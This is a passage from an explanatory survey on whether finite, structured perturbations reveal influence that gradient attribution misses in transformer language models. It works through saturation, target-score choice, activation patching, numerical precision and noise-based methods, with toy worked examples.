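# Whether small structured perturbations reveal influence that gradient attribution misses in language models

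## Gradient attribution and the claim that it misses influence

Gradient attribution methods estimate how much each part of a language model's input, or each component inside the model, contributed to a given output. They use the derivative of the output with respect to that part, treating a steep slope as a large contribution and a slope near zero as a small one. However, a derivative describes only very small changes, and a model's response can be flat around one input and steep a short distance away. Some researchers have therefore argued that gradient attribution overlooks tokens and components that matter, and that changing them by a finite, well-chosen amount would reveal their influence. Whether they are right is partly a question of calculus, partly of how trained models behave, and partly of what "influence" means.

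### From tokens to a prediction

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The usual design is the decoder-only transformer, in which each position draws on earlier positions but not later ones. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the model's computation as a running sum. A lookup table turns each token into an embedding, a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers. Each layer adds two more vectors to it, one from an attention block and one from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and the running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts the residual stream at the final position into one number for each vocabulary token, called its logit. The softmax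 function then converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Attention carries information between positions. Each attention head computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for that position and every earlier one. The attention score is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their number of dimensions. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one, and the head outputs a weighted average of value vectors from the same positions. When one score is much larger than the rest, its weight is close to one and barely responds to a small change in the score. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, suggests that large dot products may push the softmax into regions with extremely small gradients, and divides by the square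 root to counteract this. The 1.61-billion-parameter model in *OPEN-1B* (2026) also normalizes the queries and keys themselves to stop the scores from growing too large.

The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear activation function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The outputs of the activation function are the activations of the MLP's neurons. Common activation functions are flat or nearly flat for strongly negative inputs, so a neuron in that range stays off under small changes. Normalization comes before each block. In the Llama models, whose design strongly influenced Qwen and Mistral according to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), this step divides the vector by its length and multiplies it by a constant. The block therefore receives the direction of the residual stream but not its length,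 and a given addition changes the block's input less when the vector is already long.

All three operations make the output logits a nonlinear function of the embeddings, as do the products of queries with keys and of attention weights with values. Without them, the logits would be a linear function of the embeddings, and the gradient would be the same at every input.

### Scoring tokens by slope or by trial

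An attribution method needs a single number to explain, called the target score. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) uses the log-probability of the next token given all the preceding ones. Another common choice is the difference between two logits. For the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Parts of the model that only make a name more likely to follow raise both logits equally, so their effect cancels out in the difference. The choice of score matters because a token can determine whether a name comes next without affecting which name it is.

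Tokens are discrete, so the target score *f* has no derivative with respect to a token. Gradient attribution instead differentiates *f* with respect to *x*ᵢ, the embedding of token *i*, which gives one slope for each coordinate of the embedding. Researchers reduce these slopes to one number per token in two main ways. One is to take the length of the gradient vector, which is the largest change in *f* per unit of distance that any tiny move of the embedding could produce. The other, called gradient times input, is to take the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, which also gives the score a sign. Scoring all the tokens takes one forward pass through the model and one backward pass, which computes derivatives from the output back to the input.

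Perturbation methods alter the token and run the model again. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes occlusion, which masks or replaces a token and records the change in a target score such as a log-probability, and ReAgent, which substitutes plausible alternatives for the token. Other variants delete the token or add random noise to its embedding. These methods measure a finite difference, the change in *f* over a step of definite length. They need at least one forward pass for every token, and the result depends on whether the replacement is, for example, a zeroed embedding, an average embedding or another real word.

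On a linear function the two approaches cannot disagree. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use the example of two investments, *x*₁ and *x*₂, that grow over ten years into the capital

C = 1.05·*x*₁ + 10·*x*₂

Suppose that *x*₁ is 100,000 dollars and *x*₂ is 1,000, so that C is 115,000. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so gradient times input gives contributions of 105,000 and 10,000. Perturbation gives the same numbers, since setting only *x*₁ to zero lowers C by 105,000 and setting only *x*₂ to zero lowers it by 10,000. Setting both to zero lowers C by the sum of the two losses. The slopes also predict the effect of any other step. For example, adding 50,000 to *x*₁ raises C by 52,500, which is 1.05 times the step. Even here, the raw slope and the contribution are different quantities, because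 an extra dollar raises C more in *x*₂, while most of the existing capital came from *x*₁.

Ancona and colleagues proved that the scores of single inputs add up to the effect of removing any group of them only if the model behaves linearly, and that in this case gradient times input, occlusion and several related methods give identical scores. All the methods also agreed on a very shallow network that classified film reviews, because each word contributed almost independently of its context. When a model is not linear, the scores can differ because occlusion with a zero baseline equals the input multiplied by the output's average slope between zero and the input's actual value, while gradient times input uses only the slope at the actual value. If the output rises steeply as the input increases from zero but levels off before the actual value, occlusion gives the input a large score and gradient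 times input gives it a score near zero.

### The same choice inside the model

For attention heads, neurons and other internal components, the counterpart of masking is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on the actual prompt and on a reference input, a second prompt that differs in some chosen respect, and stores the activations from both runs. The researcher then runs the actual prompt once more, overwrites one component's activation *a* with its value *a*′ from the reference input, and lets the later layers recompute. In Nanda's example the reference input has "Mary gave the bag to" in place of "John gave the bag to", which flips the correct answer. The effect of the component is

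effect = *f*(actual prompt, with *a* replaced by *a*′) − *f*(actual prompt)

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, patch a component's activation from the altered prompt into the one with the wanted answer. They define the component's contribution as the size of the effect, averaged over many pairs of prompts. Nanda patches in the opposite direction, which tests whether a single activation is enough to restore the wanted answer.

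Every component needs a forward pass of its own, and there can be a great many components. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching replaces the rerun with an estimate from the gradient:

estimated effect = (*a*′ − *a*) · ∂*f*/∂*a*

Here the derivative is evaluated on the actual prompt, and the dot product runs over the coordinates of the activation. Gradient times input is the same formula, up to its sign, with zero as the reference value. Two forward passes give *a* and *a*′ for all components, and one backward pass gives all the derivatives, so only the dot products remain to be computed. Nanda compares the compute required for GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 25 heads. Patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution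 patching takes about as much compute as four forward passes, since a backward pass takes roughly twice as much as a forward one. It therefore uses about 1/30,000 of the compute.

The method remains in use because it saves computation. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) applies it to arithmetic prompts and their sign-flipped versions, because one forward pass per unit would be intractable in a large model. The score is the difference between the log-probabilities of the model's two answers. But Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) point out in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that the estimates can be far from the measured effects. An analyst can patch the components with the highest estimates directly and discard those that have no effect, but this check misses any component with a real effect and an estimate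 near zero. Nanda therefore argues that such false negatives matter far more than false positives. According to Kramár and colleagues, one class of false negatives arises when the value on the actual prompt lies in a flat region of a nonlinearity, such as a softmax with one dominant score, and the value on the reference input lies outside that region.

### The claim and its four premises

Pramanik and colleagues make a similar claim about input tokens. Their method, HETA, combines attention paths, curvature and masking into one score, and they explain in an appendix why they think gradients are insufficient. They start with a toy network of a single neuron whose gradient is zero, then extend the point to transformer language models. They argue that attention patterns can route influence away from certain tokens, and that saturating activations can make gradients nearly zero in a neighborhood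 around an input. Yet "modest, structured perturbations to those tokens can meaningfully alter the output distribution" at a later position, they write.

The passage gives no measurement or citation for this sentence, and it does not define "modest" or "structured". A natural reading of "structured" is that someone has chosen the direction or grouping of the change for a reason, for example by moving an embedding towards that of another real token or by altering several tokens together. The formal statement in the body of the paper is much weaker than this claim about language models. It is only that the derivative of *f* along one coordinate can be zero even though *f*(*x* + ε*e*ᵢ) differs from *f*(*x*) for some ε > 0, where *e*ᵢ is a unit step along that coordinate. ε has no upper limit, so an enormous step would satisfy the condition, and a step along a single coordinate of an embedding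 has no particular structure.

A near-zero slope also has an innocent explanation, which is that the token does not matter. If the model's weights let nothing from a token reach the prediction, its gradient is zero and every perturbation of it leaves the output alone. For the claim to hold, perturbation must separate tokens of this kind from those whose influence a flat region conceals. That takes four premises:

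1. A slope can vanish where influence exists.
2. Trained language models are in that state on ordinary prompts.
3. A modest, well-chosen change leaves it.
4. The resulting change in output measures influence on the original prediction.

A single function with a flat region shows that a gradient can vanish in this way. How often a trained model operates in such regions can only be determined by measurements on real models and prompts. There is some reason to expect this to happen less often than the toy example suggests, because scaling attention scores and normalizing queries and keys both counteract attention saturation. A transformer also has many paths from a token to the output, and the gradient sums over all of them, so one saturated head does not necessarily bring the total near zero.

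The claim depends on the perturbation being modest. If the output changes only once an embedding has moved as far away as an unrelated word's embedding, small perturbations do no better than the gradient, and ordinary masking would have found the influence anyway. If a smaller change is enough, but only in one direction out of thousands, the method needs a way to find that direction without trying them all.

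Even a large and reliable response to a perturbation may not measure how much the original words contributed. In the prompt about John and Mary, changing "went to the store" to "went to see Alice" would very likely lower the probability of "Mary" as the next word, because Alice is now a candidate for receiving the bag. The drop would show that the model is sensitive to what appears in that position, but "the store" could still have contributed almost nothing to the answer "Mary" in the original sentence.

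## When a near-zero slope hides an influence

A target score is saturated when its slope is near zero but a larger change to the input or activation would still alter it. Let *x* be an embedding or an internal activation, *u* a unit vector, and *t* the distance moved along *u*. The gradient predicts that the target score *f* will change by *t* times its slope at *x* along *u*, while the actual change is the finite difference *f*(*x* + *tu*) − *f*(*x*). The score is saturated along *u* if the slope is close to zero but the finite difference is large for some *t* within an agreed limit.

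### Four causes

A unit that is switched off has no slope. The toy network of Pramanik and colleagues is

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2)

where ReLU(*z*) equals *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. At (0, 0) the sum inside the ReLU is −2, so the output and both slopes are 0. Raising *x*₁ to 2.1 brings the sum to 0.1, and the output with it. Smooth activation functions have the same problem in a milder form. Softplus, log(1 + e^*z*), has a slope of 0.0025 at *z* = −6. From there the gradient predicts that raising *z* by 6 will add 0.015 to the output, but it actually adds 0.69.

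Attention saturates when one score dominates. Kramár and colleagues point out that if only one key changes, the attention weight *s* on that position is a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) of its attention score. The slope is *s*(1 − *s*), which is 0.25 when the weight is 0.5 but only 0.001 when it is 0.999. The slope is just as small at a weight of 0.001, so a position that the head almost ignores is saturated as well. Suppose replacing the key with one from a reference input lowers the weight from 0.999 to 0.5. The attention score falls by 6.9, and multiplying that change by the initial slope gives a predicted drop in weight of 0.007, while the actual drop is 0.499.

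Saturation shrinks the gradients through queries and keys but not through values. A head's output is linear in the values, so its slope with respect to the dominant position's value vector is the attention weight, 0.999. A token can therefore have almost no gradient through its key and a large one through its value, so saturated attention is a bigger problem for someone scoring keys and queries than for someone scoring input tokens.

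A cap on a sum creates a different kind of flat region. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a small network that computes min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂) for inputs of 0 or more. At (1, 1) the inputs sum to 2, so the output is capped at 1 and both slopes are 0. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, and the output falls to 0 only if both inputs do. Shrikumar and colleagues present the example as a problem both for gradients and for methods that remove one input at a time. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the equivalent arrangement inside a model as an OR gate, in which either of two components is enough. They suggest that redundant attention heads can form such gates in real transformers.

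Finally, two steep paths can cancel each other. Suppose that a component with activation *a* adds *a* directly to the target score, and that a later component reads *a* and subtracts tanh(*a*), a curve with a slope of 1 at zero that levels off on both sides. At *a* = 0 the two paths have slopes of 1 and −1, so they cancel. Yet raising *a* to 2 raises the score by 1.04, because the paths then contribute 2 and −0.96. Partial cancellation also causes errors. Kramár and colleagues note that if a direct and an indirect effect nearly cancel, a small error in estimating the indirect one can make the estimated total orders of magnitude too small. For instance, effects of 1 and −0.9 add up to 0.1, but if the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total is 0.001.

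If the later component subtracted exactly *a*, the finite difference would also be zero. Changing the earlier component alone would then never reveal that two paths depend on it. A researcher would have to block one of the paths to find out.

### Confident predictions and the choice of target score

The target score can itself be saturated, even when every unit and head inside the model responds freely. The log-probability of a token *y* is its logit *z*ᵧ minus a term that all the logits share:

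log *p* = *z*ᵧ − log Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The slope of a token's log-probability with respect to its logit *z*ᵧ is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the token. A small rise in the logit therefore raises the log-probability by half as much when *p* is 0.5, but by only a thousandth as much when *p* is 0.999. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) points out that going from 99% to 99.9999% changes the log-probability by only 0.01, although the logits have to change a great deal. The log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), rise by 9.2 over the same range.

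By the chain rule, this factor reaches every token in the prompt:

∇ log *p* = (1 − *p*) · ∇ log(*p*/(1 − *p*))

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the identity for gradients with respect to the model's weights, and it also holds for embeddings. Since all the tokens of a prompt share the same *p*, a confident prediction shrinks their scores equally. Their ranking doesn't change, so no token becomes a false negative relative to the others. The shrinkage becomes a problem when someone applies a fixed threshold to the scores or combines scores from predictions of differing confidence.

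Yu and colleagues ran into the second problem in training-data attribution, which scores training documents instead of prompt tokens. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. A document's score combines contributions from all its tokens, and using the log-probability suppresses the contributions of tokens the model predicts confidently, including tokens that state the fact. One dataset had 50 documents for each of 50 facts, plus irrelevant documents written in the format of the test questions. A method that compares the gradients of question and document placed only 1% of the correct documents in the top 50. Without any perturbation, switching to the log-odds raised this to 35%, and also counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised it to 100%.

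An unsuitable target score can even make every slope exactly zero. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) consider the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token distributions before and after a change to the input. This divergence is never negative and is zero at the original input, so the original input is a minimum and the gradient there is zero for every token, whether or not the token influences the prediction.

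Explaining a logit difference avoids these problems. Subtracting one log-probability from another cancels the shared term and leaves *z*ᵧ minus the logit of the alternative. This difference has a slope of 1 in *z*ᵧ at any level of confidence. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when different scores disagree. In their example of using log-probability instead, a patching experiment on GPT-2 medium with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of", the log-probability of the answer levels off after layer 17. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) also attributes logits instead of probabilities, because the derivative of the final softmax vanishes for very confident predictions.

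A single raw logit is less suitable because part of its value is arbitrary. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) notes that GPT-2's raw target logits are around −100, and recommends subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary or using a logit difference. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, however, a logit difference can rise merely because the wrong answer has become less likely, which can happen when a patch damages the model indiscriminately.

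Changing the target score also changes what the attribution explains. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, applied integrated gradients to a model's answers to 120 questions, using the logit, log-probability and probability of the same generated tokens as target scores. The resulting rankings of the prompt tokens had rank correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 would mean identical order. Log-probability and probability agreed least, even though their gradients at any single input differ only by a factor of *p*, the generated token's probability, and so rank the prompt tokens identically. Integrated gradients average over inputs with different values of *p*, so the rankings can differ. Patching results also depend on the score. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that in GPT-2 XL, the last token of a sentence's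 subject appeared more important when the effect was measured by probability than by logit difference.

Pramanik and colleagues use the log-probability as the target score, so some of the flatness they describe on confident predictions comes from that choice. A logit difference would remove that part, but not the flatness caused by inactive units, saturated attention, caps or cancellation.

### Whether the inactive unit had any influence

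The toy network is meant to show that a slope can be zero where influence exists, but it is a weak example. Pramanik and colleagues call the move from (0, 0) to (2.1, 0) "a small displacement". The closest point at which the unit begins to switch on is (1, 1), at a distance of 1.41, and *x*₁ alone has to move by more than 2. These distances can't be compared with the size of the starting point, because its length is zero. The 2 in the formula is also arbitrary. With 0.02 in its place, the unit would switch on at a hundredth of the distance, and with 200, at a hundred times the distance, but the gradient at (0, 0) would be zero in every version. The example therefore proves only that some step changes the output, as does the formal statement in the paper.

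The output at (0, 0) is 0, so if attribution is supposed to explain what produced the output, scores of zero are arguably correct for both inputs. An inactive unit could arguably explain why an output is not higher, but that explanation depends on the comparison point. Having *x*₁ at 0 lowers the output by 0.1 compared with (2.1, 0), but contributes nothing compared with (−1, −1), where the unit is also off.

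The capped sum is better evidence. Its output is 1 and would be 0 without the two inputs, yet the gradient for each input is zero. Saturated attention is also good evidence, because substituting an actual key from another prompt can halve the attention weight while the gradient predicts almost no change. Both cases show that an input can have influence where the slope is zero or close to it, but only saturated attention supports perturbing one thing at a time.

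### Three meanings of influence

People who agree on the calculus can still disagree about the inactive unit, because "influence" may mean sensitivity to tiny changes, contribution relative to a reference input, or potential effect under some other input. The table gives the scores for *x*₁ under each meaning in the two toy networks.

| Meaning of influence | Typical measurement | Inactive unit at (0, 0) | Capped sum at (1, 1) |
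|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to tiny changes | Length of the gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Contribution relative to a reference input | Patching, occlusion, DeepLIFT | −0.1 relative to (2.1, 0); 0 relative to (−1, −1) | 0, 0.5 or 1 relative to (0, 0), depending on the method |
| Potential effect under some other input | Search over replacements | 0.1 at *x*₁ = 2.1, and more beyond it | 0 if only *x*₁ changes, within the range 0 to 1 |

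Liu and colleagues defend sensitivity as a measure of influence. They measure how far the model's final hidden state extends in a chosen direction, and define a token's influence as the length of that quantity's gradient. Semantic Scope uses the direction that raises the target token's logit, Temperature Scope uses the one that makes the whole prediction more confident, and Fisher Scope uses the one in which a small move changes the next-token distribution most. The KL divergence has zero gradient at the original input, so Fisher Scope uses its curvature, which at that point depends only on the model's first derivatives. In one example, Semantic Scope traced a prediction that a person was "liberal" to the word "Columbia".

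To test the scores, Liu and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured how far the log-probability of the correct token fell. They used six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and 1,000 passages from each of two datasets, one of stories with a missing last word and one of German–English translations. For Llama-3.2 1B on the stories, the average fall was 0.26 for randomly chosen tokens, 1.28 for a variant of gradient times input and 1.32 for Fisher Scope. The best Scope significantly outperformed the best other method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. One comparison was inconclusive, and integrated gradients did better on translation with Gemma-3 4B.

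Liu and colleagues conclude that local sensitivity is a reliable proxy for causal relevance. The large margin over random tokens does show that derivatives detect some of the tokens that matter. But every method in the comparison except random choice uses derivatives, so the comparison would not reveal influential tokens that they all miss. Masking each token in turn could have checked for these. The margin also depends on the replacement. With a padding token instead of zeros, the Scopes were best or tied for best everywhere, but for translation with Gemma-3 1B the best score was 1.04, compared with 0.85 for random tokens. Liu and colleagues list "linearized causality" as a limitation, since their scores describe the model only very close to the input.

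Activation patching and occlusion measure contribution relative to a reference input. DeepLIFT, proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues, divides the difference between the actual and reference outputs among the inputs. At each nonlinearity it replaces the derivative with the average slope between the two runs, and it multiplies these slopes together in the backward pass. The capped-sum network computes *h* = ReLU(1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂) and outputs 1 − *h*. Between the reference (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), the quantity inside the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and *h* falls from 1 to 0, so the average slope is 0.5. Each input is assigned a contribution of 0.5, which accounts for the whole output of 1. *DeltaTrace* (2026) applies a similar rule to attention, using slopes that convert the change in attention scores between two runs exactly into the change in attention weights. For a weight that falls from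 0.999 to 0.5 because its own score drops by 6.9, this slope is 0.072, whereas the derivative at 0.999 is 0.001.

The criticism that gradients are misleading where they are zero predates the transformer. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), the first version of the DeepLIFT paper, applied this criticism to the sigmoid and tanh gates of earlier networks.

Even with the same reference input, however, different methods can give different scores. Removing *x*₁ from (1, 1) changes the capped sum by 0, while adding it to (0, 0) changes the sum by 1, and DeepLIFT's score of 0.5 is halfway between. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the opposite happens when both components are necessary, as in an AND gate. Removing either one then destroys the output, but restoring only one does not bring it back. Shrikumar and colleagues also found that, for min(*x*₁, *x*₂), their simpler rule gives all the credit to the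 smaller input, although both matter. They added a second rule to correct this.

Researchers must also choose the reference. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list options including zeros, the average input, a sample from the training data and a paraphrase of the sentence. They argue that every attribution method relies on such assumptions, and that researchers should report theirs along with the scores.

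Pramanik and colleagues write that perturbations "can" alter the output, which fits the definition of influence as potential effect. Potential effect is measured by trying other inputs, and its value depends on which inputs are allowed. It is useful for finding changes that would flip a model's answer, but it does not describe what produced the existing answer. A zero gradient at (0, 0) and an output of 0.1 at (2.1, 0) are both correct. Since almost any token has a potential effect under some replacement, the claim needs a measure of "modest" based on the language model itself, such as the typical length of its embeddings or the distance between two words' embeddings.

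## How large a small perturbation has to be

A perturbation can reveal influence hidden by a flat region only if it moves the input or activation out of that region. Researchers can find the distance to the region's edge with a short calculation for a single attention head, but they have to measure it for a whole language model.

### Why a tiny step adds nothing

Let *d* be the vector added to an embedding or activation *x*, so that the finite difference is *f*(*x* + *d*) − *f*(*x*). After a fraction *s* of the straight-line move from *x* to *x* + *d*, the score is changing at the rate ∇*f*(*x* + *sd*) · *d*, by the chain rule. Adding up this rate over the whole move gives

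*f*(*x* + *d*) − *f*(*x*) = *d* · ∫₀¹ ∇*f*(*x* + *sd*) d*s*

The integral is the average gradient along the segment, whereas gradient attribution uses only the gradient at *x*.

As the step shrinks, the average gradient along it approaches the gradient at *x*, so the finite difference divided by the step length approaches the slope at *x*. If the slope along the chosen direction never exceeds η over the first *t* units, a step of length *t* changes the score by at most η*t*. A step that ends inside the flat region therefore barely changes the score.

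### The step that moves a saturated head

In an attention head with only two positions, the weight *s* on the first position depends only on the gap between the two attention scores, which equals log(*s*/(1 − *s*)). For the earlier example of a weight of 0.999, the gap is 6.9.

Lowering the first score by 1 reduces the gap from 6.9 to 5.9 and the weight to 0.9973, a drop of about 0.002. The slope at the starting point predicts a drop of 0.001, so this step reveals hardly more than the gradient does. Lowering the score by 7, slightly more than the 6.9 needed to halve the weight, produces a drop of 0.52, while the slope predicts 0.007. Most of this drop occurs after the score has fallen by 4.7, when the weight is still 0.9.

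A gradient taken partway along the step gives a better estimate. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses the gradient at the midpoint between two activations to estimate the effect of swapping one for the other. For the step of 7, the midpoint gradient predicts a drop of 0.22, which is much closer but still less than half the true value. Integrated gradients, covered in a later section, average the gradient over many points along the step.

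The score reduction needed to bring the weight from *s* to *s*′ is

log(*s*/(1 − *s*)) − log(*s*′/(1 − *s*′))

The second term is zero when *s*′ is 0.5, so the step that lowers the weight to one half equals the logarithm of the original odds. The table compares this step with the slope.

| Starting weight | Slope | Drop when the score falls by 1 | Drop when the score falls by 7 | Fall in score needed to reach 0.5 |
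|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.89 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.017 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.0017 | 0.52 | 6.9 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 or less | 0.10 | 9.2 |

Each extra nine in the attention weight divides the slope by about ten but adds only 2.3 to the required step. Going from a weight of 0.9 to 0.9999 makes the slope 900 times smaller but the step only about four times longer. This favors perturbation, because the gradient can be too small by orders of magnitude without the edge being orders of magnitude away. The formula also holds for a head with many positions if only one score changes, because that position's odds are then relative to a fixed total for all the others.

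Attention scores are scaled dot products, not distances between embeddings, so moving a key by a vector of length *t* changes its score by at most *t* times the length of the query, divided by the square root of the number of dimensions. With 64 dimensions and a query of length 20, lowering the score by 7 requires moving the key by at least 2.8. That would nearly replace a key of length 3 but only modestly change one of length 30.

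### Rounding errors limit the smallest steps

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so they round results. *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (2025) uses the standard model of this rounding, in which each arithmetic operation returns the true result multiplied by 1 + δ, where δ is no larger than the machine precision. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many language models use, the numbers just above 1 are 0.0078 apart. Adding 0.003 to a coordinate equal to 1 therefore leaves it at 1, and the perturbation is lost before the model computes anything.

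Rounding also affects the output. If a program stores the example's attention weights in bfloat16, 0.999 rounds to 1. Lowering the score by 0.5 gives a true weight of 0.9984, which also rounds to 1, so the measured drop is zero. Lowering it by 1 gives 0.9973, which rounds to 0.9961. The measured drop is then 0.0039, more than twice the true drop.

*Induced Numerical Instability* (2026) bounds the error in a computed output by approximately

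*L*ε‖*x*‖ + ε‖*f*(*x*)‖

where ε is the machine precision and *L* limits how fast the output can change with the input. The bound does not depend on the size of any perturbation. A finite difference subtracts two outputs that each contain such an error, so as the step shrinks, the error stays about the same while the real change vanishes. Dividing by a tiny step to obtain a slope then magnifies the error.

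In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) measured these effects in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B by adding small vectors to the input embeddings and recording the final hidden state. With 32-bit numbers, the smallest vectors did not change a single bit of Llama's output. In one test, the largest vector with no effect averaged about 10⁻¹⁰ in length. This length varied by only about a factor of three across 4,096 directions, although the model's true sensitivity ranged from nearly zero to 615. At slightly larger lengths, rounding errors dominated and the direction hardly mattered. By a length of 0.1, the differences between directions had reappeared. Switching to bfloat16 moved these transitions to larger lengths, and switching to 64-bit numbers moved them to smaller ones.

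An unchanged output after a tiny step is not evidence of saturation. A very large ratio of output change to step size also does not show that the model is sensitive. In one direction with a true sensitivity of 615, a single measurement gave more than 900. Averaging ten runs with slight random noise brought the estimate down to about 600.

*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) compares finite differences with exact derivatives in GPT-2 Large, using bfloat16 and perturbing the model's weights instead of its inputs. The error was large for very small steps because of rounding, and for big steps because the function is nonlinear. The best step size lay in between, and the paper recommends finding it separately for each model. The paper treats nonlinearity as error because its aim is to estimate a derivative. Someone looking for influence that the gradient misses wants to measure that nonlinearity,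 so only the lower limit on step size, set by rounding, still applies.

### Large steps replace the original context

A large enough step changes the output of almost any model, but by then little of the original activation may be left. Because of normalization, each block receives only the direction of the residual stream, so the change is easy to quantify as an angle. Adding a perpendicular vector of equal length turns the activation by 45°. Adding one three times as long turns it by 72°, and the original activation then accounts for only a tenth of the squared length of the block's input.

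When a perturbation moves an activation towards another prompt's activation, the natural upper limit on its size is the distance between the two. A step of this length is ordinary activation patching. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that two activations entering layer 6 of GPT-2 small were 81.6 apart on average, and that moving towards another activation changed the output more than moving along the difference between two unrelated activations. Moving towards another activation also subtracts the original one, so part of the response may come from removing the old content instead of adding the new. Large steps can also create activations unlike any that real text produces, which makes the response harder to interpret.

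### One-sided and central differences

A researcher can step in one direction only, or in both directions and combine the results. For a smooth function, the two one-sided changes along a direction *u* are

*f*(*x* + *tu*) − *f*(*x*) = *at* + *bt*² + *ct*³ + …

*f*(*x* − *tu*) − *f*(*x*) = −*at* + *bt*² − *ct*³ + …

where *a* is the slope and *b* is half the second derivative. Half the difference between them is the central difference, *at* + *ct*³ + …, in which the terms with even powers of *t* have cancelled. *Scaling Recurrent Neural Networks to a Billion Parameters with Zero-Order Optimization* (2025) describes both kinds of difference as ways to train a model without computing gradients. For this purpose the cancellation is useful, because it brings the estimate closer to the true slope.

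Central differences can miss hidden influence. At a symmetric peak, the target score falls equally on both sides, so the central difference is zero for every step size, even though a step in either direction has a large effect. The KL divergence from the original prediction has the same problem at its minimum, because it rises in both directions and the two increases mostly cancel.

Saturation is often stronger in one direction than the other. In the attention example, lowering the score by 7 reduces the weight by 0.52, but raising it by 7 adds only 0.001. The central difference is 0.26, which is about half the effect of lowering the score and hides that almost all of the change comes from lowering it. Keeping both one-sided results avoids this and takes no extra runs.

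### What random noise can reveal

Some methods add random noise to the input instead of taking a chosen step. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many noisy copies of the input. LIME records the model's outputs for many altered inputs and fits a simple model to them. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that SmoothGrad and a version of LIME for continuous inputs have the same expected scores. If *a* follows a normal distribution with mean *x* and covariance matrix Σ, both methods give

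Σ⁻¹ cov(*a*, *f*(*a*))

In one dimension, with normal noise of variance σ² around *x*, the best-fitting straight line through the noisy samples has slope cov(*a*, *f*(*a*))/σ². The derivative of the normal density *p*(*a*) is −(*a* − *x*)*p*(*a*)/σ², so integration by parts turns cov(*a*, *f*(*a*)) into σ² times the average of *f*′(*a*). Dividing by σ² shows that the slope equals the average gradient.

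The size of this kind of noise determines what the method can detect. Measuring outputs instead of gradients does not by itself recover any hidden influence. In the attention example, the average slope is still 0.001 when the score varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, but it rises to 0.0016 with a standard deviation of 1 and to 0.035 with 7.

Random noise also spreads over all the coordinates. In GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 coordinates, a noise vector of length 56 typically moves the activation by only about 2 along any one direction. If the edge of a flat region is nearby in only a few directions, the noise vector has to be very long to reach it. This is one reason to choose the direction deliberately.

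Agarwal and colleagues derived bounds on the number of samples that SmoothGrad and the local linear fit need. The bound for SmoothGrad grows with the logarithm of the number of input coordinates, while the bound for the local linear fit grows slightly faster than the number of coordinates. In their experiments, which did not involve language models, both methods needed far fewer samples than the bounds specify, and scores settled after fewer samples when the noise was smaller. Inside a flat region, however, scores would quickly settle near zero, so agreement between repeated runs does not show that the noise was large enough. Methods that add noise to token embeddings, such as Noiser, therefore depend heavily on the chosen noise scale. Sarpong and Commey say researchers should report the distribution of perturbations as one of their assumptions, because it defines which inputs count as local.

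The theorem does not cover masking or replacing whole tokens. These are single, often large steps to particular points, and their effect can differ greatly from the average effect of random noise.

### Flat regions in trained language models

Several groups have measured how far they can move an activation before a language model's output changes sharply. They usually alter the residual stream in an early layer at the last position, where the model predicts the next token.

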